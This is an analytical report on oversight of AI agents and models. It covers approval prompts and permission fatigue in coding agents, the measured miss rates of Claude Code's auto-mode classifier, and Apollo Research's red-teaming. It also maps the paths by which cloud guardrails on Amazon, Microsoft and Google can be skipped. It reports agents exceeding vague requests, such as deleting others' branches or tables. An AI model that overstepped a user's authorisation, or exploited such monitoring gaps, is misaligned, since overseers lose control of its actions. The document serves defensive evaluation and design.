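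Developers need to read the prompts even if they check the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code. They surveyed a non-representative sample of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so ignorance of the risk is probably not the main cause. The difference may arise because heavy users hear about more incidents and see more prompts.

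Approval prompts often give users little help in judging what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists a user complaint that the prompts in Claude's desktop app have no option to explain the command, which encourages people to approve without thinking.

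One way developers can stop the prompts is to write an allow rule, a line in a settings file that approves matching commands in advance. A rule might cover only the command that runs the project's tests, or it might cover any command that starts Python. The broader rule comes close to approving everything, because a Python script can delete files or send them over the network.

Developers can also click "don't ask again" on a prompt, which turns one approval into a lasting permission. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, and say tools should not treat them as stable preferences.

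The most drastic choice is a bypass mode, which skips almost all the prompts. Peter Steinberger, a developer who blogs as steipete, wrote in 2025 that he had run Claude Code this way for two months. He said it saved him an hour a day and nothing had gone wrong. He knew the agent could in theory wreck his system, so he kept hourly backups.

His reasoning fits the inequality in the previous section. The prompts took him an hour a day, and the backups reduced his own loss from an incident. But a backup can't retract a password an agent has posted online or repair someone else's server, so it does much less to reduce other people's losses.

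### How many developers skip prompts

Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but only 61 per cent of plans, which are longer proposals setting out what the agent intends to do. Sixty-two per cent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

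The 97 per cent approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. Most commands an agent proposes are harmless, so an attentive developer would approve most of them too. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. Plans are a poor comparison, because a developer may reject one for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design.

The settings are better evidence, because an allow rule stops the prompt from appearing at all. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allowed every shell command and another 43 per cent had rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers practically equivalent to allowing every command. If both percentages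 refer to all active users, nearly all the users with an allow rule had a very broad one.

UpGuard (2026), a cybersecurity company that sells products for managing such risks, found similar permissions when it analysed more than 18,000 public configuration files for coding agents on GitHub, where developers share code. About one in five let the agent delete files without restriction, and almost as many let it save changes to the project's main repository automatically. Of the files, 14.5 per cent let the agent run any Python code and 14.4 per cent let it run any JavaScript through Node.js.

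UpGuard counted files, although it describes some of these figures as shares of developers. One developer may have published several files, and a team may share one. Developers also tend to keep personal settings on their own machines, which may be why UpGuard's figure for Python is so far below Anthropic's 43 per cent.

### Would people notice a dangerous command?

Anthropic tested this directly with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

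The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which reviews commands in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
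|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but 5 per cent of those it allowed. The commands that the classifier allowed were apparently harder for people to spot too.

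People also refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because even fresh testers approved about five dangerous commands in six. Some may not have understood what they were reading. Others may not have cared, since they had nothing to lose in the test environment, whereas a developer who could lose a month of her own work has more reason to read the prompt.

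The table also leaves out harmless commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The result means little without a false-positive rate, which Anthropic measured separately.

Another experiment, by Yan, found that people approve actions they should refuse. According to Salerno and colleagues, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The study compared approving each action, leaving the review to a model, and writing policies in advance. The policies stopped the least overreach, and people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up. Asking developers to write better rules in advance may therefore not help much.

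### The classifier that replaced the prompts

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made this classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It calls the arrangement auto mode. Later versions extended the default to interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan.

In auto mode, each action goes through a series of steps, and the first one that applies settles the matter. Anthropic documents a number of exceptions, but the main order is this:

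1. The developer's own rules run first. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets the action through without review. Auto mode sets aside allow rules that are broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as those for every shell command or for any Python command, and restores them when the developer leaves the mode.
2. Claude Code approves most file reading, and edits to files in the project folder, without review. Edits to certain protected files, such as the agent's own configuration, don't qualify.
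3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude Code sends the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job.

When the agent fixes the refund page, its reads and edits are allowed at the second step. Its tests run under a narrow allow rule if the developer has written one. The classifier reviews the command that installs a package.

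The classifier is a language model. It receives the developer's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the explanations might persuade the classifier to accept a bad action, and that a file or web page might contain hostile instructions. Leaving this material out also deprives the classifier of useful facts. If the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123" and the developer never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

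Review takes up to two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no and favours blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about it at more length. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4 per cent. But the second pass allowed some dangerous actions that the first had flagged. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, the first pass alone missed 6.6 per cent, and the two together missed 17 per cent.

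The developer can lift some blocks by asking for the action explicitly. In the documentation's example, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. Other blocks are hard denies, which no request can lift. The built-in hard deny covers sending code, secrets or other private data to an outside destination. If the agent tried to post the retailer's error log on a public website to get help, the classifier should block it even if the developer had approved the post. She would have to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

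Hard denies can still be bypassed. Anthropic lets developers replace the built-in lists of rules with their own, and a narrow allow rule can let through a destructive version of a command before the classifier receives it. A limit stated only in the conversation, such as telling the agent not to publish anything, is weaker still. The classifier will normally enforce it, but it rereads the instruction from the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

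Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in the resulting prompt. If the classifier gives no usable verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

A false positive does less harm here than in a shop's chat window, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At the rates above, the classifier would correctly block about 8 and wrongly block about 40, so only one block in six would be right. Few developers would tolerate 40 needless interruptions, but the agent can retry after each block without involving them, which makes them less likely to switch the classifier off. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its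 engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

### Evidence from real sessions and hired attackers

In May and June 2026, Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

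This comparison benefits from covering developers' own projects, but the developers weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or may have given the agent easier work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 25 of them seriously harmful, and the systems flagged all 25 in each mode. If they flagged 400 manual sessions and 1,040 auto-mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3 per cent for manual mode and 2.4 per cent for auto mode, even though both modes were equally harmful. Anthropic's post doesn't give the counts needed to rule this out.

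For a harder test, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of the ones the classifier missed. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether the code was public. Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Overall, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

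The hidden attacks make it unlikely that Anthropic had merely fitted the classifier to the examples it was shown. But these rates come from Anthropic, and Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) doesn't give any. It does confirm that the exercise took place and that Anthropic carried out Apollo's recommendations. It also lists what counts as a user's authorisation as an open question for developers of such monitors.

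Another commissioned test measured how well the agent resisted instructions planted in material it reads. The test is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because Anthropic's latest models resisted more than 99.9 per cent of the attempts even in bypass mode.

Anthropic, which sells the product, therefore ran or paid for all the favourable evidence so far. The results could still be right, and an advantage of 800 commands to 6 is too large to be due to chance. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a developer who often writes about the security of coding agents, accepted that approving every few steps doesn't keep people safe. But he noted that the classifier still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation.

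### Why an independent test found 81 per cent missed

An independent test published four months before Anthropic's post had a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not. For example, a developer might ask an agent to delete old branches (parallel versions of the code) without saying whether that includes her colleagues' branches.

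*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Machine Heart's summary of the work, describes a test with 128 scenarios. The four kinds of task were clearing out branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files produced by earlier work. Each came in 32 versions, which varied how precisely the request named its target, how much a mistake could affect and how risky the setting was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Another Claude model, with human checks, judged that 142 of them exceeded the user's permission, and auto mode let through 115 of those, or 81 per cent.

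Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17 per cent comes from actions that the classifier never reviewed. In 93 of the 253 cases, the agent edited a file inside the project folder, which auto mode approves at the second step, without classifier review. Agents often did this when the command they expected to use was missing. The published counts and rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses were edits of this kind.

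The classifier reviewed the other 64 and allowed them. Ji and colleagues found that, among the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3 per cent of those that exceeded the user's permission and wrongly blocked 31.9 per cent of the legitimate ones. File edits therefore can't account for most of the gap.

The rest of the difference probably comes from how hard the cases were. Anthropic examined the classifier's misses and found that it had usually detected the danger but misclassified something the user had said as consent. Ji and colleagues built a test in which nearly every case depends on whether the user's words amount to consent. They attribute the difference between their figure and Anthropic's to the different workload and don't regard the two results as contradictory. The table compares the main tests of auto mode.

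| Test | Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, invented cases | 1,000 attempts to send data to outsiders | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research, after the improvements | Artificial attacks in real coding sessions | 7% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | One clearly dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions | 11% |
| Anthropic, employees' sessions | 52 real cases of an agent going too far | 17% |
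| Ji and colleagues | 142 actions beyond the limits of a vague request | 81% |

The 52 real cases give the closest estimate of the miss rate in everyday use, but with so few of them the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. They also came from Anthropic's own staff, who may give clearer instructions than other people. A developer who often writes vague requests should expect a higher miss rate. Anthropic has changed the classifier since Ji and colleagues tested it, so the current version may do better on their scenarios.

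Their study also had no human reviewers, which limits what it can show about replacing prompts. When a request is vague, the user has an advantage over the classifier because she knows which branches she meant, while the classifier has to infer it from her messages. Anthropic's testers had no such advantage, because their command would have been dangerous whatever they wanted. Manual approval might beat the classifier on vague requests if the user reads the prompt carefully, even though it lost badly on obvious dangers.

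Some dangers are hidden from both auto mode and a developer who sees only the command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because the user had asked for exactly those commands. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other updated a database and also deleted three tables. The paper proposes running the command in an isolated copy first and reporting its effects to the approver. With the report, the median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without it.

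### Prompts can still be switched off

Auto mode is only a default, and a developer can leave it by pressing two keys. Bypass mode also remains available, though Anthropic warns developers to use it only in isolated environments where the agent can't damage the host computer, and the program asks them to accept responsibility the first time. In this mode, deny rules still apply, and the program still asks before running commands that would delete something as important as the user's home folder. A further option, reported in October 2026, removes even this deletion prompt, according to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic advises using it only in environments where losing everything would be acceptable. An organisation's administrators can disable bypass mode through managed settings, but a developer working alone has no administrator to do this.

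The new default also has the least effect on the people it would help most. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip all prompts and arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. The tester experiment suggests that few people review carefully, which is a fair argument for changing the default. But developers who have set bypass mode as their default keep it unless they agree to switch, which Claude Code may ask them to do once. Anthropic has not published how many agreed.

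## Mandatory guardrails on the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds

Developers in larger companies usually have an administrator. If the company rents its models through one of the big clouds, the administrator can set guardrail rules outside the application's code. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models through Bedrock, Microsoft through Foundry, and Google through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. All three companies run the guardrails on their own servers.

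When a developer wants less screening than the administrator does, Amazon Bedrock can run the administrator's guardrail anyway. Microsoft Foundry's policies report the developer's settings but let the application keep running, and Google lets a single project's setting override the organisation's.

### Amazon: the guardrail runs whether or not the developer asks for it

A Bedrock guardrail is a saved set of filters that can block harmful content, chosen topics or particular words, and remove personal details. Developers apply a guardrail by naming it in a model call, so they can bypass it by leaving the name out. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) describes a way for administrators to prevent this. AWS customers already write access rules that determine which people and programs may use which services. Since March 2025, these rules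 can also require a particular guardrail, and Bedrock then rejects model calls that don't name it.

If the furniture retailer's administrator adds this condition, a developer who forgets the guardrail in the new phone app will find out the first time she tests it, because every call will fail. Without the condition, the omission might go unnoticed. But each team still has to name the guardrail in its own code, and the condition checks only which guardrail the request names. Bedrock lets callers tag the parts of a message they want screened, so a request could name the right guardrail and still leave much of its text unscreened.

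In April 2026, AWS released a method that doesn't depend on the application's code. It relies on the way large customers arrange their AWS accounts. The retailer might have one account for its website, one for marketing and one for the warehouse, all joined in an organisation under a single management account. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, an administrator in the management account can choose a guardrail that Bedrock then applies to model calls from the member accounts. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) sets out the procedure, which comes down to four steps:

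1. The administrator creates the guardrail in the management account and saves a numbered version, which nobody in the member accounts can alter.
2. The administrator shares the guardrail with the member accounts, and each account gives the programs that call models permission to use it.
3. The administrator writes a policy that names the guardrail and its version, and attaches it to the whole organisation, a group of accounts or a single account.
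4. When a program in one of those accounts calls a model, Bedrock runs the guardrail on the prompt and the reply, even if the request doesn't mention it.

The rule therefore sits in the organisation's policies, outside the accounts where developers work. Developers can add screening but can't remove any. An account's administrator can enforce a second guardrail, and the application can name a third. Bedrock runs all of them and applies the strictest setting where they differ. For example, if head office blocks threats of medium and high severity, a customer-service team can't use its own guardrail to allow the medium ones so that customers can quote a rude driver.

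Running several guardrails also causes more mistaken blocks, as in the earlier example of five checks. AWS charges for each guardrail it runs and counts the usage against the limits of the account that made the call. The website team may therefore have to request a higher limit because of a check that head office chose.

The administrator also decides which models the rule covers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples* describes a list of models to include and a list to exclude, and a model on both lists is excluded. Embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning, don't support guardrails, and Bedrock returns an error if the policy applies one to them. If the retailer's product search uses an embedding model, the search will stop working unless the administrator excludes that model.

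Excluding an embedding model from guardrails adds little risk, because it can't write a harmful reply. But AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also lists two text models that don't support guardrails, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5. An administrator has to either do without these models or let developers use them with no Bedrock guardrail.

The policy also determines whether the guardrail checks all text (the comprehensive setting) or only text the developer has tagged (the selective setting). AWS suggests the selective setting for administrators who trust their developers to tag the right text, for example in an application that mixes customers' messages with text somebody has already checked. If the developer tags nothing, the selective setting covers the whole conversation but not the application's standing instructions.

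Comprehensive screening is the default for both. However, AWS's sample policy sets the standing instructions to selective, so an administrator who copies it leaves those instructions unscreened unless developers add tags. Similarly, in an enforcement guide published in January 2026, while the feature was in preview, AWS tells administrators to ignore developers' tags so that nobody can use them to bypass the guardrail, but the guide's example policy honours the tags.

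A numbered version keeps a guardrail's settings fixed, but its decisions can still change. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, AWS periodically updates the models behind the filters, and the updates apply automatically. Bedrock may therefore block a message today that it allowed last month, even if the retailer has changed nothing. Published figures give little indication of how often Bedrock wrongly blocks or allows a message. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) advertises that guardrails help block "up to 88%" of harmful content, a best-case figure given without a false-positive rate.

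Central control also makes administrators' mistakes more damaging. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that an incorrect or malformed guardrail identifier makes every Bedrock call fail across the part of the organisation that the policy targets. One typo could disable both the customer-service assistant and the marketing team's copywriting tool. AWS's *Using resource-based policies for guardrails* describes a smaller failure, in which Bedrock refuses model calls from any program that lacks permission to use the enforced guardrail. AWS advises administrators to try a new policy on a few accounts first and to watch the activity log for alerts about invalid policies.

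In all these cases, the mistake stops the application but doesn't send unscreened text to a model. Gaps where the guardrail never runs are more worrying. An AWS policy applies only in the regions (groups of data centres) it names, and the administrator has to create a guardrail in each one.

Bedrock also has two endpoints, or addresses to which programs can send model calls, and one of them, bedrock-mantle, doesn't support guardrails. AWS recommends the other one for new applications, but developers have no financial reason to choose it, because the same model costs the same on either endpoint, according to AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. In its announcement, AWS promises enforcement on every model call, which is hard to reconcile with bedrock-mantle's lack of support for guardrails. An administrator would be wise to test that endpoint or forbid its use.

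### Microsoft: filters on by default, policies that only report

On Bedrock, no guardrail runs until someone chooses one. In Foundry, Microsoft assigns a default guardrail to every model deployment, meaning a model a customer set up for its applications to call. The guardrail system covers the models Microsoft sells through its Azure cloud, except audio models. Its filters screen for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, among other things.

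The filter rates text as low, medium or high severity in each category. Any customer can choose the lowest level to block, but even the least strict setting open to everyone blocks high-severity text. Only customers that Microsoft has approved can turn a filter off.

A filter set to "low" flags text of low severity and above, so it blocks the most text. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* in 2024 correctly called this the strictest setting. Microsoft's newer guide describes the same behaviour but labels "low" the least restrictive setting and "high" the most restrictive. A developer who relies on those labels could easily loosen a filter while trying to tighten it.

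To turn a filter off, a customer has to apply through an online form. As late as December 2025, Microsoft accepted applications for full control only from customers it calls "managed", and nobody could become one at the time. The newer guide mentions only the approval and the form, but Microsoft still rejects some applicants. In *azure openai api content filtering problems*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, Bell (2026) reported that Microsoft had turned down a request for modified guardrails. The thread concerned an application whose ordinary prompts were likely to discuss the subjects the filters look for. Müller and nonplasmic had described similar trouble on the forum.

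In Foundry, an agent's guardrail can check the user's message, each request the agent sends to a tool, the tool's answer, and the final reply. If a developer assigns a guardrail to an agent, it completely replaces the one on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail checks for violence in the user's message and the final reply but not in tool calls, so Foundry doesn't screen the tool calls for violence. The retailer's administrator might find a strict guardrail on the model and wrongly conclude that the customer-service agent uses it. Agent guardrails are still in preview and cover only agents built in Microsoft's agent service.

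An administrator who wants stricter standards than Microsoft's can write a guardrail policy. According to Microsoft, she selects the minimum settings, then applies them to a whole subscription (a unit in which Azure customers manage their resources) or to a smaller group of resources. She can exempt particular deployments, such as test systems or old applications that can't meet the new requirements. Azure Policy, a general system that checks customers' settings against rules, then scans the deployments.

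Microsoft's guide to its policies on minimum levels of filtering sets out a procedure for reporting deployments that fall short. A lax deployment appears in a list with the label "Violations detected", and someone with the right permissions can click "Fix now" to change its settings. The procedure has no step that blocks the deployment, although Microsoft's wording suggests that a policy can do so. The policies "mandate" the minimum levels, and the guide refers repeatedly to enforcement.

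Microsoft's reference list of built-in policies shows the effects each policy can have, such as "Audit", which records a violation, and "Deny", which blocks the change that would cause one. In March 2026, the list included four policies on content filtering, all in preview, which offered only "Audit" and "Disabled". Another policy, which limits the models a firm may deploy, also offered "Deny". Azure Policy can therefore block a deployment that uses an unapproved model, but the built-in policies on that list could only report one with a lax filter. Microsoft may have added a "Deny" option for content filtering since then.

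Reporting is still useful, because Azure Policy's next scan would flag the raised threshold that the retailer copied from its test settings to the live website. But the assistant would keep answering customers with the looser filter until somebody fixed the setting. If the looser setting went live at 9 p.m. on a Friday and the administrator fixed it at 9 a.m. on Monday, the assistant would receive 250,000 requests in between, at the retailer's rate of 100,000 a day.

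The administrator can use the policies that do block to close off other routes. Besides approving models, she can restrict which networks reach the service and forbid access by key, so that every caller has to sign in with an identity that Microsoft's systems can check. Those identities would at least distinguish the customer-service assistant from the intern's experiment.

### Google: minimum settings that a project can override

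In Google's screening service, Model Armor, developers write templates, which are saved sets of filters and thresholds, and administrators write floor settings, which are the minimums those templates must meet. According to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, Model Armor rejects a new or edited template that is laxer than the minimum. If the minimum requires the hate-speech filter to act even on low-confidence matches, a developer can't save a template that acts only on medium- and high-confidence ones.

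This check doesn't catch templates that developers wrote before the minimum existed. If the customer subscribes to one of the two higher tiers of Google's security dashboard, Google creates a high-severity warning there for those templates, and somebody then has to tighten them.

Floor settings can also screen calls to Google's Gemini models directly, even when a request names no template. They apply this screening per project, which might hold the resources for one application. "Inspect only" logs violations and lets the request proceed, while "inspect and block" stops it. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* gives a command that turns the screening on. The default is "inspect only", so an administrator who only runs this command will detect violations without blocking them.

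Customers can set minimum requirements for an organisation, a folder of projects, or a single project. When these conflict, the one set at the lowest level applies. In Google's example, a folder requires a filter against malicious links, and a project inside it requires a filter against attempts to manipulate the model. Templates in that project have to follow the project's requirement and include the second filter. Customers can also select "Disable" for a project, which removes the minimum it inherits.

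An organisation's floor is therefore a default that each project can change. Changing it is easier than setting it, because Google provides a settings page for projects but requires commands or code to set a floor for a folder or the whole organisation. The organisation's floor binds developers only if they can't edit their project's floor settings. Google has a separate administrative role for editing these settings, which a firm can withhold from developers. If the retailer lets each team administer its own project, the teams can override the organisation's floor.

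A single request can also override the project's floor settings by naming a template, which Model Armor then uses instead. This is usually harmless because Model Armor checks a template against the minimum when the developer saves it, but a template saved before the minimum was set won't have had that check. Each template also specifies whether to inspect or block, and the violations that Google lists concern filters and confidence levels, not this setting. An administrator who has set the floor to block should test what happens when a template only inspects.

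The screening also covers less traffic than the word "floor" implies. It works for Gemini models but not for other companies' models on the same platform, and it doesn't read uploaded documents such as PDFs. According to Google Cloud's *Overview* of these integrations, it screens only text, and only replies that the application receives in one piece. It therefore doesn't cover streamed replies, which many chat products use to show text as the model writes it.

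The gap for streamed replies can lead developers to switch the floor off. Kong, which makes gateway software, offers a component that sends traffic to Model Armor from the customer's own gateway. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* recommends disabling Google's floor if the two conflict, because the floor fails in some modes, including streaming, and interferes with analytics. A customer who follows this advice still has a check, but only on traffic that goes through the gateway.

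Google also documents three situations in which the platform skips the screening and continues with the request: Model Armor doesn't operate in a region where the platform does, it is temporarily unreachable, or it has an internal error. Google acknowledges that unscreened prompts and replies can occasionally get through as a result. But a request fails if it names a template that doesn't exist in the region that handles it, and Google says that the blocking mode still reports permission and quota errors.

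Quota errors could be common in a large application. Google's default quota is 1,200 Model Armor calls a minute for each project, and a request uses two calls if Model Armor checks both the prompt and the reply. An application with a million requests a day would average about 694 requests a minute, or 1,389 calls, so it would exceed the default even with steady traffic. The retailer, with 100,000 requests a day, would average about 139 calls a minute.

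A developer who gets a normal reply can't tell whether the screening found no problem or was skipped, according to *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, part of the documentation for Promptfoo, a tool that tests AI applications. The guide recommends turning on Google's logging and counting skipped checks separately.

### When the filter itself is down

Suppose an application receives a million requests a day and its filter is available 99.9 per cent of the time. In general, if *N* is the number of requests and *a* the filter's availability, about

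*N*(1 − *a*)

requests arrive while the filter is down. Here that is 1,000,000 × 0.001, or 1,000 a day. If the system fails open, about 1,000 requests reach the model unscreened. If it fails closed, the system refuses about 1,000 requests.

If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, as in the retailer's example, about one of those 1,000 unscreened requests a day is harmful. A filter that catches 90 per cent of harmful requests would miss about 100 a day at this volume even if it never broke down. Failing open would raise that to about 101, while failing closed would block about 999 harmless requests a day.

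In the earlier example, which used invented costs, the guardrail prevented £900 of harm for every 100,000 requests, so letting 1,000 requests through unscreened would lead to about £9 of harm. Each wrong block cost the retailer 20p and the customer 30p, so refusing 1,000 requests would cost about £500. With these numbers, a shop should let its assistant fail open. Failing closed would be worthwhile only if each incident caused more than 55 times as much harm. It would therefore be worthwhile for a bank whose agent could lose £100,000 in one incident, compared with £1,000 for the shop.

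Averages slightly understate the risk of failing open, because outages aren't spread evenly over the year. An availability of 99.9 per cent allows almost nine hours of downtime a year, and if that happened all at once, about 365,000 requests would go unscreened. Anyone who noticed the outage and wanted to misuse the application could do so for hours. If the system failed closed instead, the assistant would be out of service for that whole time.

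Whether Model Armor blocks harmful requests or only inspects them matters far more than either kind of outage. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the 1,000 harmful requests in a day would detect 900. In inspect-only mode it would log all 900 and block none, whereas failing open during outages would let through about one of them a day. Administrators with little time should first make sure that the filter is in blocking mode.

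The rules described here show what happens in an outage only for Google's cloud. Bedrock refuses requests because of set-up mistakes (wrong identifiers, missing permissions and unsupported models), but this doesn't show what happens when a correctly configured guardrail fails. Foundry's policies don't show this either, because they concern a deployment's settings. Customers with a strong preference about what happens in an outage would need to ask Amazon and Microsoft before relying on their filters.

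### The three clouds compared

Bedrock's organisation-wide enforcement comes closest to a control that developers can't bypass, if the administrator deals with the second endpoint and the excluded models. The table applies the six questions from the first section to each cloud's main way of setting minimum guardrails.

| | Amazon Bedrock enforcement | Microsoft Foundry filters and policies | Google Model Armor floor settings |
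|---|---|---|---|
| Where does it run? | In Bedrock, on each covered model call | Filters run in Foundry; a separate scan checks their settings | In Model Armor, which Google's platform calls for Gemini requests |
| Who holds the credentials? | The developer's program, which also needs permission to use the guardrail | The developer, though an administrator can forbid shared keys | The developer's project; the platform's own account needs permission to use Model Armor |
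| Who can edit the settings? | The organisation's administrator; developers can only add guardrails | The customer, within limits; Microsoft has to approve turning filters off | Whoever administers the project's floor settings, even against the organisation's wishes |
| What other paths exist? | Excluded models, regions the policy omits, and the bedrock-mantle endpoint | Agents with their own guardrail, audio models and deployments with exceptions | Streamed replies, documents, models other than Gemini, and projects that disable the floor |
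| What happens when it fails? | Calls fail after a wrong identifier or missing permission | A deployment that violates a policy keeps running | Requests proceed unscreened if Model Armor is unreachable or has an error |
| Who sees that it was off? | The administrator, by checking the policy in force and the alerts in the activity log | The administrator, after the next scan | The administrator, if somebody turned on logging |

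The practical difference between the three clouds comes mostly from who can edit the guardrails. If the customer-service team wants a looser filter than head office does, Amazon Bedrock still applies head office's filter. Microsoft Foundry allows the looser filter, but shows head office a violation if head office has written a policy. On Google Cloud, the project's administrator decides, so the outcome depends on whether that person works for head office or the team.

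Each of the three rules covers only traffic that passes through its own service. If the retailer's marketing team calls a model provider directly, Bedrock's policy doesn't apply to the request. Amazon and Google also sell ways to screen text for models hosted elsewhere. Developers can send text to a Bedrock guardrail without calling a Bedrock model, and Model Armor has a similar interface that returns a verdict for the application to act on. But like a guardrail library, both checks run only if the developer's code calls them. Google can also screen traffic at a gateway, including traffic to models on other clouds, without changes to the application's code, as long as the administrator can make the traffic go through the gateway.

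## Controls that model providers keep in their own hands, and who is exempted

A developer can avoid a company's gateway and cloud policies by calling the model provider directly, but the call still has to reach the provider's servers, which hold the model's weights. A classifier that the provider runs on those servers can therefore meet the earlier definition of a non-bypassable control, because it is on every path to the model and the developer can't alter it.

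Providers also sell their models through the large clouds, where they have to install the check separately. When Anthropic retrained one of its classifiers in August 2026, the new version ran first on Anthropic's own services and was due to reach the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds later, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Until then, the same request could get a different verdict depending on which service handled it.

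### What developers may adjust

Google's *Safety settings* lists five adjustable filters in the Gemini API, which developers use to call its Gemini models. The filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and prompts meant to get past the filters. A developer can set how likely text must be to be unsafe before a filter blocks it, or turn the filter off. The filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so if the furniture retailer builds its assistant on one of these models and leaves the settings alone, none of them will run.

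The filters rate text by how likely it is to be harmful, not by how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, a sentence about a robot punching someone might score higher than one about a robot slashing someone, although the second is arguably worse. A developer who blocks only high-probability text could therefore stop a mild threat and let a serious one through.

Other protections are fixed, but Google's guides list different ones. The Gemini API guide mentions content that endangers children. *Understand and configure safety settings*, for app developers using Google's Firebase service, adds cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. *Safety and content filters*, for Google's cloud customers, lists child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information. These may be different layers of one system. A retailer whose assistant repeats customers' addresses should still test it on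 Google's cloud, in case the filter for personal information blocks the replies.

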